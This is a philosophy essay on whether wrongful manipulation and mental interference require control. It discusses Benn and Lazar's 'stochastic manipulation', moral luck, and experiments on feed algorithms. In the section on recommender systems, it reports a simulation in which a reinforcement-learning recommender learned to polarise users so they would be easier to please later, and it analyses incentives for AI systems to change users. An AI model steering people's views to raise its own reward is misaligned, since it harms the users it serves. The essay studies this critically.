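Ratoff's wording also gives more weight to what the influencer is trying to do. If the rule is about ways of seeking to influence people's thinking, it may not apply to someone who changes a person's mind by accident, which would make a difference in the case of Marta's sugar bowl. This emphasis on aims brings Ratoff closer to Renzo, whose manipulator intentionally interferes with your efforts to respond to reasons, though neither requires control.

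### Is manipulation wrong only when it infringes another right?

If Sophie Gibert is correct that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, we can't say whether the wrong requires control until we know which right it infringes. The man who sends drivers to Minsk presumably infringes their right not to be deceived, and he can do that with a single lie, even if Minsk is the only place he can send them. Douglas's right could be another of these independent rights, and infringing it doesn't require control either. Control would be required only if the manipulation infringed some further right, perhaps a right not to be subject to another person's will.

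Ana's case is difficult for this approach. She didn't threaten Ben, and her remark about his mother may have been true. If his mother would have missed him, his guilt was a response to a real reason, so Ana probably didn't interfere with his mind in Douglas's sense. Gibert's view then implies that either Ana infringed some other right or she didn't wrong Ben. Someone who is sure that Ana wronged him, but can't identify a right that she infringed, has a reason to think that manipulation is sometimes wrong in itself.

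Marta infringed Owen's right against mental interference, even though she had almost no control over him and didn't clearly manipulate him. Ana manipulated Ben and had a great deal of control over him, but she probably didn't infringe that right. So even if control helps explain what is wrong with Ana's remark, it can't be what all wrongful influences have in common.

### The objection that violations would be everywhere

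In *Neurorights in question*, Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024) object that some experts define the right so broadly that people would violate it all the time. They think this trivialises some of the harms the right is meant to address. If a supermarket that pipes the smell of bread into its aisles violates the same right as a neuroscientist who rewires a person's beliefs, then we learn very little from hearing that someone has violated it.

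According to a progress report on Douglas's own research project (*Periodic Reporting for period 2*, in the European Union's CORDIS research database), the most important objection to the right was that it would make some ordinary and widely accepted influences unacceptable, including some standard marketing techniques. Opponents could also object that if a diary or a smartphone can be part of its owner's mind, as some philosophers think, then tearing a page out of the diary might infringe the right. If those philosophers are correct, Douglas would rather accept this consequence than give up the right, though he adds that we could also limit the right to the parts of the mind inside the body.

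One reply is that only significant changes count. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, define the legal right to bodily integrity as a right against significant, non-consensual interference, and propose a parallel right for the mind. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* also argues that the right needs some threshold, since friends, strangers, advertisements and the news cause anxiety, disappointment and anger every day.

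A threshold of significance excludes trivial influences such as the smell of bread, but it can't explain every case. If your partner tells you that she is leaving, the effect on your mind is very significant, yet she doesn't infringe your right against mental interference. Here the type of process that produces the effect matters. Your grief is a response to what she has told you, and you wouldn't feel it if you knew that she was joking.

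Consent helps explain why some of the remaining influences don't infringe the right. Douglas worries about a person who wears perfume to attract their date, because the scent seems to bypass reason and its effect may not be trivial. But people who go on dates know about such influences and accept them, as Todd suggested about the man wearing cologne. Consent is a weaker reply when people can't easily avoid the influence. Nobody agrees to loud music from next door, and a month of it might change someone's mood as much as Marta's pill did. A defender of the right may have to say that the neighbours infringe it, which doesn't seem absurd, since people feel that noisy neighbours wrong them.

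These replies narrow the right considerably, but they don't make infringements rare. Douglas says that some familiar kinds of online influence infringe it, and people encounter those every day. A wrong can be common, as lying is, so this frequency isn't an objection by itself. It would be one if all infringements were equally serious, but Douglas thinks their seriousness may depend on their size.

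Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel also argue that the right is superfluous, because existing ideas such as autonomy, manipulation, privacy, bodily rights and harm can explain what is wrong with most violations. Lucien's dream may be an exception, because Douglas designed it so that several of these explanations would fail. But Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel say only "most", so they could accept this exception and still doubt that we need a new right for such an unusual case. Aas replies to both objections in *In defence of mental integrity*, and argues that answering them clarifies what it would take to show that we should endorse such a right.

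Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel say that anyone who keeps the right must define it more narrowly. If the right covered only influence that involves control, the noisy neighbours would no longer violate it. But neither would Marta, or anyone who used the hit-and-miss procedure on Lucien, and these are some of the clearest wrongs. A shop manager who has learned exactly which songs make customers linger would still violate the right, even though this is the kind of influence that made the original right seem too broad.

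## Whether a low chance of success makes the wrong smaller

Douglas thinks an unreliable influence can wrong someone just as much as a reliable one. By contrast, Benn and Lazar (2021) argue in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that if you successfully manipulate someone, you wrong them more severely the more likely you were to succeed when you acted, other things being equal. This seems to support the graded version of the control requirement, on which less control means a lesser wrong.

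According to Benn and Lazar, manipulation is wrong for two reasons. It undermines the victim's autonomy, and it shows disrespect, because the manipulator treats the victim as a subordinate whose will she can take over. If a con artist talks you out of your savings, the damage to your autonomy is the same whether she had a 95% chance of succeeding or a 5% chance. But Benn and Lazar think successful manipulation is less disrespectful when it was unlikely to work than when it was sure to.

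Benn and Lazar mean the manipulator's own estimate of his chance of success, which can differ from how much control he has. The fruit trader who expects to fail every time, but reliably talks customers into buying whatever he needs to sell, has a low estimate and a lot of control. An inept flatterer who is certain of his charm, and for once gets his way, has a high estimate and almost no control. Benn and Lazar's principle makes the flatterer's success more disrespectful, while the graded version treats the trader's influence as more serious. Their principle also doesn't address grain. So even if it is true, it supports the graded version only with respect to reliability, and only for manipulators who judge their own abilities well.

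### One sure thing and twenty-five long shots

Their argument is a reductio, which assumes the opposite of the conclusion and derives something implausible from it. This version adds names and percentages. Vera sells worthless insurance. She knows Hugh's weaknesses, is almost certain she can manipulate him into buying a policy, and does. She also tries her tactics on 25 strangers, with about a 4% chance of success each time. Only one of them, Iris, buys a policy.

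1. When success is unlikely, an attempt that succeeds isn't much more wrong than one that fails.
2. Assume that Vera wrongs Iris as much as she wrongs Hugh.
3. Then she wrongs each of the 24 who said no almost as much as she wrongs Hugh.
4. But the 24 have much weaker complaints than Hugh.
5. So the assumption is false, and she wrongs Hugh considerably more than Iris.

The reasoning is valid, and the fourth step is hard to deny, since the 24 lost only a few minutes. The argument depends mostly on the first step, which Benn and Lazar support by pointing out that if it's wrong to do something, it's typically also wrong to attempt it. This is a reason to think the failed attempts were wrong, but not that they were nearly as wrong as the successful one.

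Their division of the wrong into two parts makes this problem worse. Suppose that we can add the parts and that a failed attempt leaves the target's autonomy intact. Here are two ways to score Vera's conduct, with invented numbers. In each sum, the first figure is for autonomy and the second is for disrespect.

| | Hugh | Iris | Each of the 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disrespect depends on the odds | 10 + 90 = 100 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 0 + 20 = 20 |
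| Disrespect is the same at any odds | 70 + 30 = 100 | 70 + 30 = 100 | 0 + 30 = 30 |

In both rows, the 24 have a much weaker complaint than Hugh. In the second row, this is only because Vera succeeded with Hugh and failed with them. Only the premise that success adds little favours the first row, and that premise holds only if the loss of autonomy is a small part of what is wrong with manipulating someone. Benn and Lazar give no reason to think it is small.

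### Moral luck

Whether success adds much to a wrong is part of a larger dispute about moral luck, which is luck that affects how we should judge people morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes a would-be murderer whose bullet misses because the victim trips. We seem to blame him less than a murderer who hits his target, although neither gunman controlled whether the victim tripped. Blaming him less conflicts with the Control Principle, which holds that we can judge people morally only for what is within their control.

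Anyone who holds firmly to that principle will find Benn and Lazar's first premise attractive, because Vera did the same thing to Iris as to the other 24, and Iris happened to be in the mood. But one can keep most of the principle and still reject the premise. On Michael Zimmerman's view, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a successful murderer is responsible for a death and an unsuccessful one is not, but both may be equally blameworthy. Similarly, Vera may deserve no more blame for her approach to Iris than for her approaches to the other 24, and still have wronged Iris more. Benn and Lazar's conclusion is about how severely the manipulator wrongs the victim, so a premise that holds only for blame doesn't support it.

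The first premise also has an awkward consequence if we extend it to attempts that were likely to succeed. Suppose Hugh's phone had rung as he was picking up the pen, and he had left without signing. If success adds only 10 points out of 100, Vera would have wronged him nearly as much as she actually did. Some people will accept this, but it means that most of Hugh's actual complaint is about what Vera was prepared to do to him rather than what happened to him.

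### What the odds reveal about the manipulator

The claim that disrespect varies with probability comes from Lazar's work on the ethics of war. In the article that Benn and Lazar cite for their principle, Lazar (2015) argues that killing an innocent person is a greater wrong the more probable his innocence was at the time. This is meant to explain why killing innocent civilians is worse than killing innocent soldiers. The probability in that argument is the probability that the victim is innocent, not that the attack will succeed.

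Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, extends the idea to the chance that an act will kill anyone at all. In Lazar's example, Allie is about to demolish a building. In one version she has checked it and thinks there is a 1% chance that someone is inside. In another she hears a voice, which might come from a television, and puts the chance at 80%. In both versions she goes ahead and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. Lazar thinks she wrongs him more in the second version, because her act shows how little his life matters to her.

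He supports this with simple decision theory. Allie is sure to get the commercial benefit of the demolition. If she goes ahead at an 80% risk of killing Bruce, she must value that benefit at least 0.8 times as much as not killing an innocent person, so she treats an innocent life as worth at most 1.25 times the profit on a demolition. At a 1% risk, we can infer only that she treats it as worth at most 100 times the profit, which may still be disrespectful but is much less so.

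This reasoning doesn't carry over to Vera. Allie profits whether or not anyone dies, whereas Vera profits only if her manipulation works. Let p be her chance of success, G what she gains from a sale, and H the weight she gives to the buyer's loss. If trying costs her nothing, she will try whenever

p × G ≥ p × H

and p cancels out. Her attempt shows that she puts her gain above the buyer's loss, and it shows this equally at 4% and at 96%. If trying costs her some effort, c, the condition becomes

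G ≥ H + c/p

and a smaller p means that H must be smaller for the same gain. By Lazar's own method, then, someone who goes to the same trouble for a long shot shows slightly more disregard for her target, not less.

Tadros (2018), in *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, reaches a similar conclusion without the algebra. A man shoots at two innocent people, intending to kill both. He has a 20% chance of hitting the first and an 80% chance of hitting the second, and he kills both. Tadros denies that the first killing is less bad than the second. A reckless driver can say in his defence that he probably wouldn't hit anyone, but the gunman can't, because he was trying not to miss. This is why a sniper's sentence doesn't depend on how far away he was or how good a shot he is. Benbaji (2018), in *The Lesser Evil Dilemma for Sparing Civilians*, agrees that a killer's inexperience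 doesn't make an intentional killing less wrong.

Lazar uses an example to argue that a lower chance of success does make the wrong smaller. Allie spins the barrel of a gun with 1,000 chambers, pulls the trigger and kills Bruce. Lazar thinks she surely wrongs Bruce more if she loaded 999 bullets than if she loaded one. He suggests that if some people don't see the difference, it's because her evil intention dominates their judgment.

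Many people will share his reaction to the gun, but it may have another explanation. Someone who loads one bullet when she could have loaded 999 is holding back, which is evidence about her attitude to Bruce, whereas the beginner isn't holding back. Manipulators differ in the same way. A salesman who knows that mentioning a customer's dead wife would close the deal, but sticks to compliments, shows the customer a little more respect than one who uses every tactic he has. A salesman who uses every tactic he has but is bad at it doesn't deserve the same credit.

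Tadros allows one exception, for people who have to try but don't want to succeed. In his example, a boss will harm a man unless the man tries his hardest to kill someone. If the man knows he is inept, trying is easier to justify. A call-centre worker is in a milder version of this position if his manager makes him read out a manipulative script and he hopes nobody falls for it, so a low chance of success makes a difference in his case too.

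Lazar himself says that disrespect doesn't require ill will, and that "indifference is sufficient". This fits a fraudster who sends the same email to a million strangers, expecting a hundred to reply. She may think of them only as addresses, and it's hard to see how the low response rate makes her attitude to the hundred any more respectful. Lazar distinguishes what an act shows from what else the person would have been willing to do, so he could say that her wider callousness is a fact about her character, but sending the email already shows that she puts her gain above their losses.

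Lazar replied to his critics in *Strengthening moral distinction* (2018), and three years later he and Benn still relied on the 2015 article. He also argues that people have an interest in security, meaning not having to rely on luck to avoid being wronged. This second argument may support the graded version better. Hugh needed far more luck to escape Vera than the strangers did, which seems a real difference and doesn't depend on inferring disrespect from the odds. But Benn and Lazar don't use this argument, and it would make insecurity an extra wrong on top of the manipulation, one that Vera also does to people she fails to persuade.

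### Ten million small chances

Benn and Lazar's principle matters most for what they call automated influence, the use of AI to gather data about people and target them with interventions meant to change their behaviour. They think such interventions, particularly online advertising, have only a small chance of changing what any one person does. If a small chance of success makes the wrong small, no individual has much to complain about. But Benn and Lazar add that the effect on a group can still be considerable, and they call this stochastic manipulation.

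Say that a campaign shows an advertisement to 10 million people, and that each has a 0.2% chance of changing their vote because of it. The expected number of changed votes is 10,000,000 × 0.002, or 20,000. If each person's response is independent of everyone else's, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that figure, is

√(10,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.998) ≈ 141

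About 95% of the time, the total will be between 19,720 and 20,280. The campaign can therefore predict the total to within 1.5%, although its best guess about any particular voter is that the advertisement will have no effect. If the 20,000 switch from one of two candidates to the other, the gap between them changes by 40,000 votes, enough to decide a close election.

The precision depends on the assumption that voters respond independently, but real voters watch the same news. Suppose an advertisement about crime changes 0.3% of votes if there is a widely reported robbery that week, and 0.1% otherwise. If the robbery is as likely as not, each person's overall chance is still 0.2% and the expected total is still 20,000. But the actual total will be close to either 10,000 or 30,000, and the standard deviation rises from 141 to about 10,000. With independent responses, the uncertainty shrinks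 relative to the total as the audience grows, but the uncertainty from a shared event doesn't, because the event affects everyone at once.

The campaign also has to find out that the figure is 0.2%, and effects that small are very hard to measure. Suppose it runs a trial in which 100,000 people see the advertisement and another 100,000 don't, and half of all voters would back its candidate anyway. By chance, the measured difference between the two groups will typically be off by about 0.22 percentage points, which is more than the effect. A forecast based on this trial would be 20,000 votes, give or take 22,000, so the campaign couldn't rule out that its advertisement was losing votes. To reduce the error to a tenth of the effect, it would need about 12.5 million people in each group, more than it intended to reach.

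The robbery makes the outcome less dependable, while ignorance of the true rate leaves it as dependable as it was but means the campaign doesn't know what it will get. Repeating the advertisement won't necessarily fix either problem. Benn and Lazar point out that repeated exposures aren't independent like rolls of a die, since someone who ignored the advertisement on Monday will probably ignore it on Tuesday.

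### Whether to judge the attempts one at a time

Even with these complications, a campaign that reaches 10 million people can often be nearly certain to change somebody's vote. A case in Lazar's earlier article suggests why this is a difficulty for the claim that the campaign shows each of them little disrespect. Allie thinks there is an 80% chance that one person is in the building, and that it is equally likely to be any of ten people, including Bruce. Bruce's chance of dying is then only 8%. Lazar thinks she wrongs Bruce just as much as if he were the only person who could have been there, though he calls the question tricky and says he hasn't reached a settled view.

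Vera had a 4% chance of succeeding with Iris, but a 64% chance of succeeding with at least one of the 25 strangers. Had she approached a hundred, that chance would have been 98%. If the disrespect shown to Iris depends on the chance of succeeding with at least one person, the relevant chance was not so low, and the reductio loses one of the two cases it needs. For the campaign with 10 million targets, the relevant chance would be practically 100%.

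Benn and Lazar could reply that Vera made 25 separate approaches, whereas Allie pressed one plunger. That reply may work for Vera, but a company that sends an advertisement to 10 million people makes one decision. Benn and Lazar could also insist that only the risk to each individual counts. Benbaji, writing about the risk that a victim is innocent, thinks assessing risk individually fits Lazar's theory better, because the theory is about the killer's attitude to particular people.

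But if the size of the wrong depends on each person's risk, a wrongdoer can make it smaller by adding targets. In a case that Benbaji adapts from Tadros, a bomber can attack a million civilians or 10,000 soldiers, and will kill exactly 1,000 people either way. Each civilian has a one in a thousand chance of dying and each soldier a one in ten chance. If the chance of being hit counts, killing the civilians is the less risky option, even though they are more likely to be innocent. Benbaji concludes that the best version of Lazar's theory should ignore the chance of being hit. Tadros likewise doubts there is a strong reason to prefer killing a random member of a group to killing a particular person.

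A company that wants 20,000 converts could try to manipulate 25,000 people with an 80% chance of success each, or 10 million with a 0.2% chance each. It would be strange if the 20,000 converts in the second group had a much weaker complaint because the company had also tried and failed to manipulate millions of others. Hugh may still have a grievance that Iris lacks, because Vera studied his particular weaknesses. But his grievance is about being singled out, and he would have it even if her research had been useless.

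Benn and Lazar accept that individuals whose view of the world changes significantly because of targeted advertising and recommender systems have suffered "a morally serious species of manipulation". They don't suggest that anyone thought such a change likely in any given case. The manipulation seems to be serious because of how much of a person's thinking it alters.

### Power over a population

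For Benn and Lazar, however, the main problem with stochastic manipulation is that it gives a few people a disturbing amount of power over everyone else, rather than what it does to the people it sways. They don't think any individual has a claim of her own to a particular distribution of power. They think a political community has to decide together how to distribute it, and nobody gave this power to the companies that have it. Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, likewise sees a threat to political equality when some groups systematically manipulate others, even if each attempt is unlikely to work.

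This objection doesn't depend on the reductio, so someone who rejects everything Benn and Lazar say about disrespect can still accept it. But it may depend on control in another way. Suppose two companies each shift 20,000 votes to the same candidate. The first picked that candidate and could just as easily have helped her opponent. The second changed the typeface in its news app. For reasons nobody understands, the new typeface makes stories about that candidate slightly more persuasive, and the next redesign might favour her opponent.

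The election result is the same in both cases, but only the first company has the power that Benn and Lazar describe, the ability to influence populations to advance its own goals. The second company could not have planned the result. So the objection from concentrated power seems to require control over the group, but not over any individual member. This control comes in degrees. If a shared shock could make the first company's campaign hurt its own candidate, the company has less power than its average results suggest.

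The second company can still be blamed. If it could have tested the typeface before an election and didn't, voters can accuse it of carelessness. If it discovers the effect and keeps the typeface because it likes the winner, it now controls whether the effect occurs, and the objection from power begins to apply. It can also experiment on its audience of millions until it learns to steer them.

Some of the damage that worries Benn and Lazar comes from citizens suspecting one another of being manipulated, and this suspicion spreads even if the attempts to influence them don't work. Benn and Lazar compare these citizens to people who think that some of their neighbours may be Cylons, the robots in *Battlestar Galactica* that look human and that a central controller can reprogram. It is hard to argue in good faith with someone whose opinions you think a company has installed. The suspicion is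 worse when only the companies know whether their influence works.

Preventing accidental shifts may also require more control. To make sure its typeface favours nobody, the second company would have to measure how each design affects people's votes and correct for any bias it found. It would then know how to favour whichever candidate it liked. Benn and Lazar see the same problem with asking platforms to promote accurate information, since a company that decides what is good for people to read has even more power over them than one that only wants their attention.

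## Recommender systems: large reach, little precision

The company with the new typeface couldn't steer anyone's vote until it measured how people voted. Most recommender systems learn from what people do on the platform and don't measure what they think, so they can change opinions and moods without anyone choosing or noticing the change.

### How a recommender learns

Suppose Nadia opens a video app. A model predicts how engaging she will find each video, based on what she and millions of other people have watched, skipped and liked, and the app ranks the videos by these predictions. The model predicts a 60% chance that she will watch a baking video to the end, but she skips it after two seconds. The training program compares the prediction with what she did and slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that similar videos get lower scores for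 people like her. It repeats this comparison and adjustment for each video and each user.

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) lists behaviour that Facebook has used in this way, including clicks, comments, cursor movements and the time people spend reading a post.

A recommender has the most control over what people see, because it chooses that directly. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts that X's algorithm picked for users with those in their chronological feeds, which show the latest posts from the accounts they follow. News organisations wrote 11% of the posts in the algorithmic feeds and 27% of those in the chronological feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feeds had about 13,200 likes on average, compared with about 2,800 in the chronological feeds.

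Recommenders also influence how much people use a platform, but less dependably. The researchers moved some users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed, and 82% of them went on to use X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Recommenders usually get no reward for changing beliefs, moods or preferences. If a month of dieting videos makes Nadia anxious about her weight, the app will record only that she watches a lot of dieting videos.

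However, some training methods could reward a recommender for changing her. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for its total success over a long series of choices, so the system may earn more reward if it shows Nadia something now that makes her easier to please later. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) studied this possibility in a simulation. According to the summary in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the system learned to polarise users with its early recommendations because it could then succeed more consistently by catering to their polarised views. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how easily people change.

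### Incentives to change users

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this kind of motive precisely. A system has an instrumental control incentive on something, such as its users' opinions, if influencing it is a way to get more of whatever the system's designers reward. The influence has to be useful and possible. A recommender might get more clicks if Nadia had grown up loving quiz shows, but it can't change her childhood, so it has no such incentive. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised an earlier definition for including events that a system couldn't feasibly bring about.

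To test for the incentive, take the system's best strategy. Then imagine keeping the posts the same but giving the user the opinions that a different choice of posts would have produced. If the expected reward changes, the system has the incentive. In symbols, U is the reward, X is the user's opinions, and X_d is what those opinions would have been if the system had made some other decision, d. The condition is

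E(U with X_d in place of X) ≠ E(U)

where E is the expected value. If several strategies are equally good, the condition must hold for all of them.

The word "control" in the name is misleading, because the condition can hold when a system has hardly any control in the sense of reliability and grain. Suppose an app can open with a calm post or an angry one, and both get equally many clicks. The angry post puts 3 users in 1,000 in a bad mood, and a user in a bad mood has a 30% chance of clicking on the next post instead of 20%. Opening with the angry post therefore gains

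0.003 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.0003

clicks per user. This makes it the best strategy, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on its users' moods. With a billion users, the gain is 300,000 clicks each time they open the app. But the angry post leaves the moods of 997 users in 1,000 unchanged, and the app has no way to produce any other mood.

The definition also concerns the best possible strategy, which a real system may never find. As with the political advertisement, effects this small are very hard to measure. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their causal diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is.

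A system can also change people without any incentive to do so. A video app that keeps its users up late may reliably make them tired the next day, but if their tiredness has no effect on its reward, the app has no instrumental control incentive on tiredness. This limits what designers can achieve by removing incentives. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's preferences would not increase its reward. The recommendations could still change those preferences by accident.

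### What happened when researchers changed the feed

Only experiments on real users can show whether anyone can steer opinions through a feed. Some show that the outcome moved in a direction the researchers had chosen, while others show only that a feed had an effect.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent experiments, used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 US election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted compassionate or thoughtful posts and demoted insults and outrage. On average, the five alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank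 by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

Four of the five alternatives were designed to reduce this hostility, so the average did move in a chosen direction, but not far. If hostility follows a bell curve, a random person with an altered feed would be less hostile than a random person with the usual one about 50.8% of the time. The researchers didn't try to increase hostility, so the study can't show whether the same methods could do that too.

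The fifth alternative added news from reliable outlets to improve people's knowledge of the news. It had no significant effect on their knowledge, but it reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, more than any of the others. This wasn't a complete surprise, because an earlier experiment with news subscriptions had also reduced hostility. Still, it is an example of influence without much control, since the ranking did not achieve its main aim but had another effect.

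In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved a combined measure of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't. The algorithm had no significant effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties.

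This experiment shows that the algorithm had an effect, but not that anyone chose the direction of that effect. The researchers decided who got the algorithm but not what it would promote, and they didn't set out to make anyone more conservative.

When Gauthier and colleagues moved people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, attitudes didn't shift back. They suggest this is because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. They can't rule out that people who choose a chronological feed differ in some way that makes them easier to influence. But if their explanation is right, a platform may be able to cause a change that it can't undo by turning the algorithm off.

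The experiment with hostile posts on X, which Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) published in *Science*, comes closest to a test of control because it both increased and reduced people's exposure to such posts. One group saw extra hostile posts. For another, the browser extension moved them down the feed, about 85 a day on average. After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Average feelings moved in the direction the researchers chose, but both estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large.

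Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. So a recommender optimized only for engagement would have gained little by favoring either kind, even though its choice could affect how people felt about their opponents. The system would have some ability to change users but little incentive to do so, which is the reverse of the usual worry.

Earlier experiments found much less. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested several changes to Facebook and Instagram: reducing reshared posts, demoting posts from like-minded sources, removing political advertisements, and replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed. None had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes, although the chronological feed substantially changed how much political content people saw. The results on X suggest one reason why. If the algorithm's influence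 persists after it is turned off, switching to a chronological feed won't show how much the algorithm has already changed people.

All of these results are averages, so they could hide larger changes that cancel out. A feed that made some people more hostile and others less hostile could appear to have no effect, like the disruptive influencer in the mayoral example.

### Who has the control?

If control requires only a goal-state and not an intention, a recommender can have some control over what people click on. But its goal is clicks, not opinions, so its effect on people's opinions doesn't by itself amount to control over them.

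The platform has more control because it sets the recommender's goal and can change it. It could make the same changes as Piccardi's team, but for every user, including on phones, which the browser extensions couldn't reach. Stray and colleagues expect this to have a larger effect, partly because people would adapt their posts to what the platform rewards. But that adaptation could also make the results harder to predict. Even if a platform could make its users more or less hostile on average, it would have only coarse control over them.

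It isn't clear whether anyone at X chose the conservative shift. Gauthier and colleagues think an algorithm's effects depend partly on what the platform's owner wants. But an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

Advertisers choose a message and often an audience, but they have little control over how any one person responds. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (White, 2024) cites evidence of this from the writer Tim Hwang. When banner advertisements first appeared in 1994, 44% of people who saw them clicked, but fewer than 1% do now. In 2009, about 8% of users accounted for 85% of clicks on advertisements, and many of those who clicked would probably have bought the product anyway. Advertising can also make a brand seem familiar or fashionable without anyone clicking, but that influence is even harder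 for an advertiser to direct.

The remaining possibility is that nobody has control. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement emerges from the actions of many parties and can't be traced to any individual's intentions. The shift on X may be an example. Activists wrote posts, the algorithm promoted them, and users chose to follow the activists, but perhaps nobody aimed at the overall result.

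### Can an algorithm manipulate without intentions?

If manipulation requires a certain kind of intention, and neither the software nor anyone behind it has one, then a feed can't manipulate anybody. In another chapter of the same book, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues explore ways to avoid this conclusion without settling whether machines have intentions.

They propose that an influence is manipulation only if the behaviour that produces it happens partly because it tends to have that influence. In one of their examples, Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement, mistakes a streak of mud for a crack and becomes anxious. The mud affects her irrationally, but it doesn't manipulate her, because its effect on people like Jane doesn't explain why it looks like a crack. By contrast, Facebook's advertising algorithm shows someone an advertisement because of how likely they are to respond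 to it. Meeting this condition isn't enough for manipulation, because the influence must also be of the right kind, for instance one that makes people's beliefs or desires fall short of some ideal.

On this proposal, whether the feed described at the start manipulates its users into anger depends on how it came to favour certain posts. The condition is met if posts rose because they made people angry enough to comment, since the anger then helps to explain why the feed shows them. It is not met if the posts rose because they were funny and the anger was incidental. The feed doesn't need reliable control in either case. For example, an advertisement that persuades one viewer in five hundred may stay in circulation because of that one viewer.

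Graff objects that we often can't explain why a complex model produced a particular output, so we may never know whether it meets the condition. This makes the proposal hard to apply, but it doesn't show that the proposal is false. Experiments could help. If a company stopped rewarding comments and the angry posts disappeared from the feed, that would be evidence that the reaction they provoked had kept them there.

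Pepp and colleagues also consider whether talk of machine manipulation is a figure of speech, like saying that a washing machine is playing pranks. They prefer to ask what we need the concept of manipulation for. If we need it partly to identify and regulate things that repeatedly influence people badly, we have a good reason to apply it to algorithms. A critic could reply that we can regulate something harmful without calling it manipulative, as we do with factory smoke.

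In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk starts with the person influenced. He argues that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whoever or whatever caused it. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello's jealousy would still count as manipulated. But injustice also explains a lot of behaviour that isn't manipulated. A nurse might take a second job because her hospital illegally underpays her, but the hospital hasn't manipulated her into taking it. Klenk accepts that only some kinds of explanation count, so his account depends on which kinds those are.

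In his chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's book, Sven Nyholm instead considers how manipulation by technology might threaten meaning in life. An answer could matter even if only people can manipulate.

We could also trace the wrong to careless designers. A company that trains software to keep people watching, without caring whether the software gives them good reasons to watch, resembles the indifferent manipulator in Klenk's earlier account. This approach avoids attributing a mind to the software. But if careful designers tested a feed thoroughly and it still harmed people in a way nobody could have foreseen, there may be no one to blame.

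### Wrongful risks to autonomy

Graff thinks manipulation is the wrong charge. In his main example, Alice is on a platform called Sharely, looking at photos of her friends at parties, and starts to feel that she stays at home too much. Sharely then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. Its algorithm has learned that people like Alice tend to click on such advertisements in this mood. If her friend Brandon had invited her to the concert at that moment, without knowing how she felt, nobody would say he had manipulated her. Graff takes this to show that manipulation normally requires an intention.

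But it is hard to find the right intention at Sharely. Companies control their public statements too carefully for us to infer much about their intentions. Each employee may truthfully deny having intended the result, and it is very controversial whether algorithms have intentions.

Graff therefore proposes that there is something wrong with an online influence if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. He compares this to negligence. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company has wronged them whatever it intended. Similarly, we can know that someone exposed workers to an unacceptable risk from asbestos without knowing which of them will get cancer because of it.

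On Graff's view, autonomy involves being able to act for good reasons and making choices that fit your commitments and plans. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Going to one concert doesn't make her less autonomous, and she may have a good reason to go. But if Sharely exploits her insecurity whenever she logs in, she may keep skipping French for things she cares about less.

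Graff thinks this is likely because the training rewards whatever gets a response, whether or not it helps people act for good reasons, and because the data can reveal passing moods. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked document in which Facebook claimed it could tell when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements.

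If Graff is right, a platform can wrong its users without having much control over what happens to them, just as the housing company can wrong people without being able to choose which wall will fall, or on whom. On this view, control matters only indirectly, because a system that can recognise and exploit Alice's insecurity poses a greater risk to her than one that can't.

Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen object that views like this assume people would have acted autonomously without the influence. They argue that chance features of people's surroundings often lead them astray anyway. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a platform can reduce a person's autonomy below its usual level.

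A more serious problem is that nobody has measured the risk very well. Scientists know that asbestos causes cancer, whereas Graff says his own examples are mostly illustrative. The feed experiments measured attitudes, and a change of attitude isn't necessarily a loss of autonomy. Some people who became more conservative on X may have found arguments there convincing on reflection. Until someone measures how often feeds lead people to act against their own reasons or plans, it will be hard to say which platforms pose a wrongful risk.

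### Value collapse

White also thinks critics have misdescribed the harm. He disputes what he calls the control argument, which is about users' control over their own attention, not anyone else's control over what they come to think. As he reconstructs it, the argument is that apps capture people's attention automatically, that people can't prevent this, and that losing control of one's attention for long periods is harmful.

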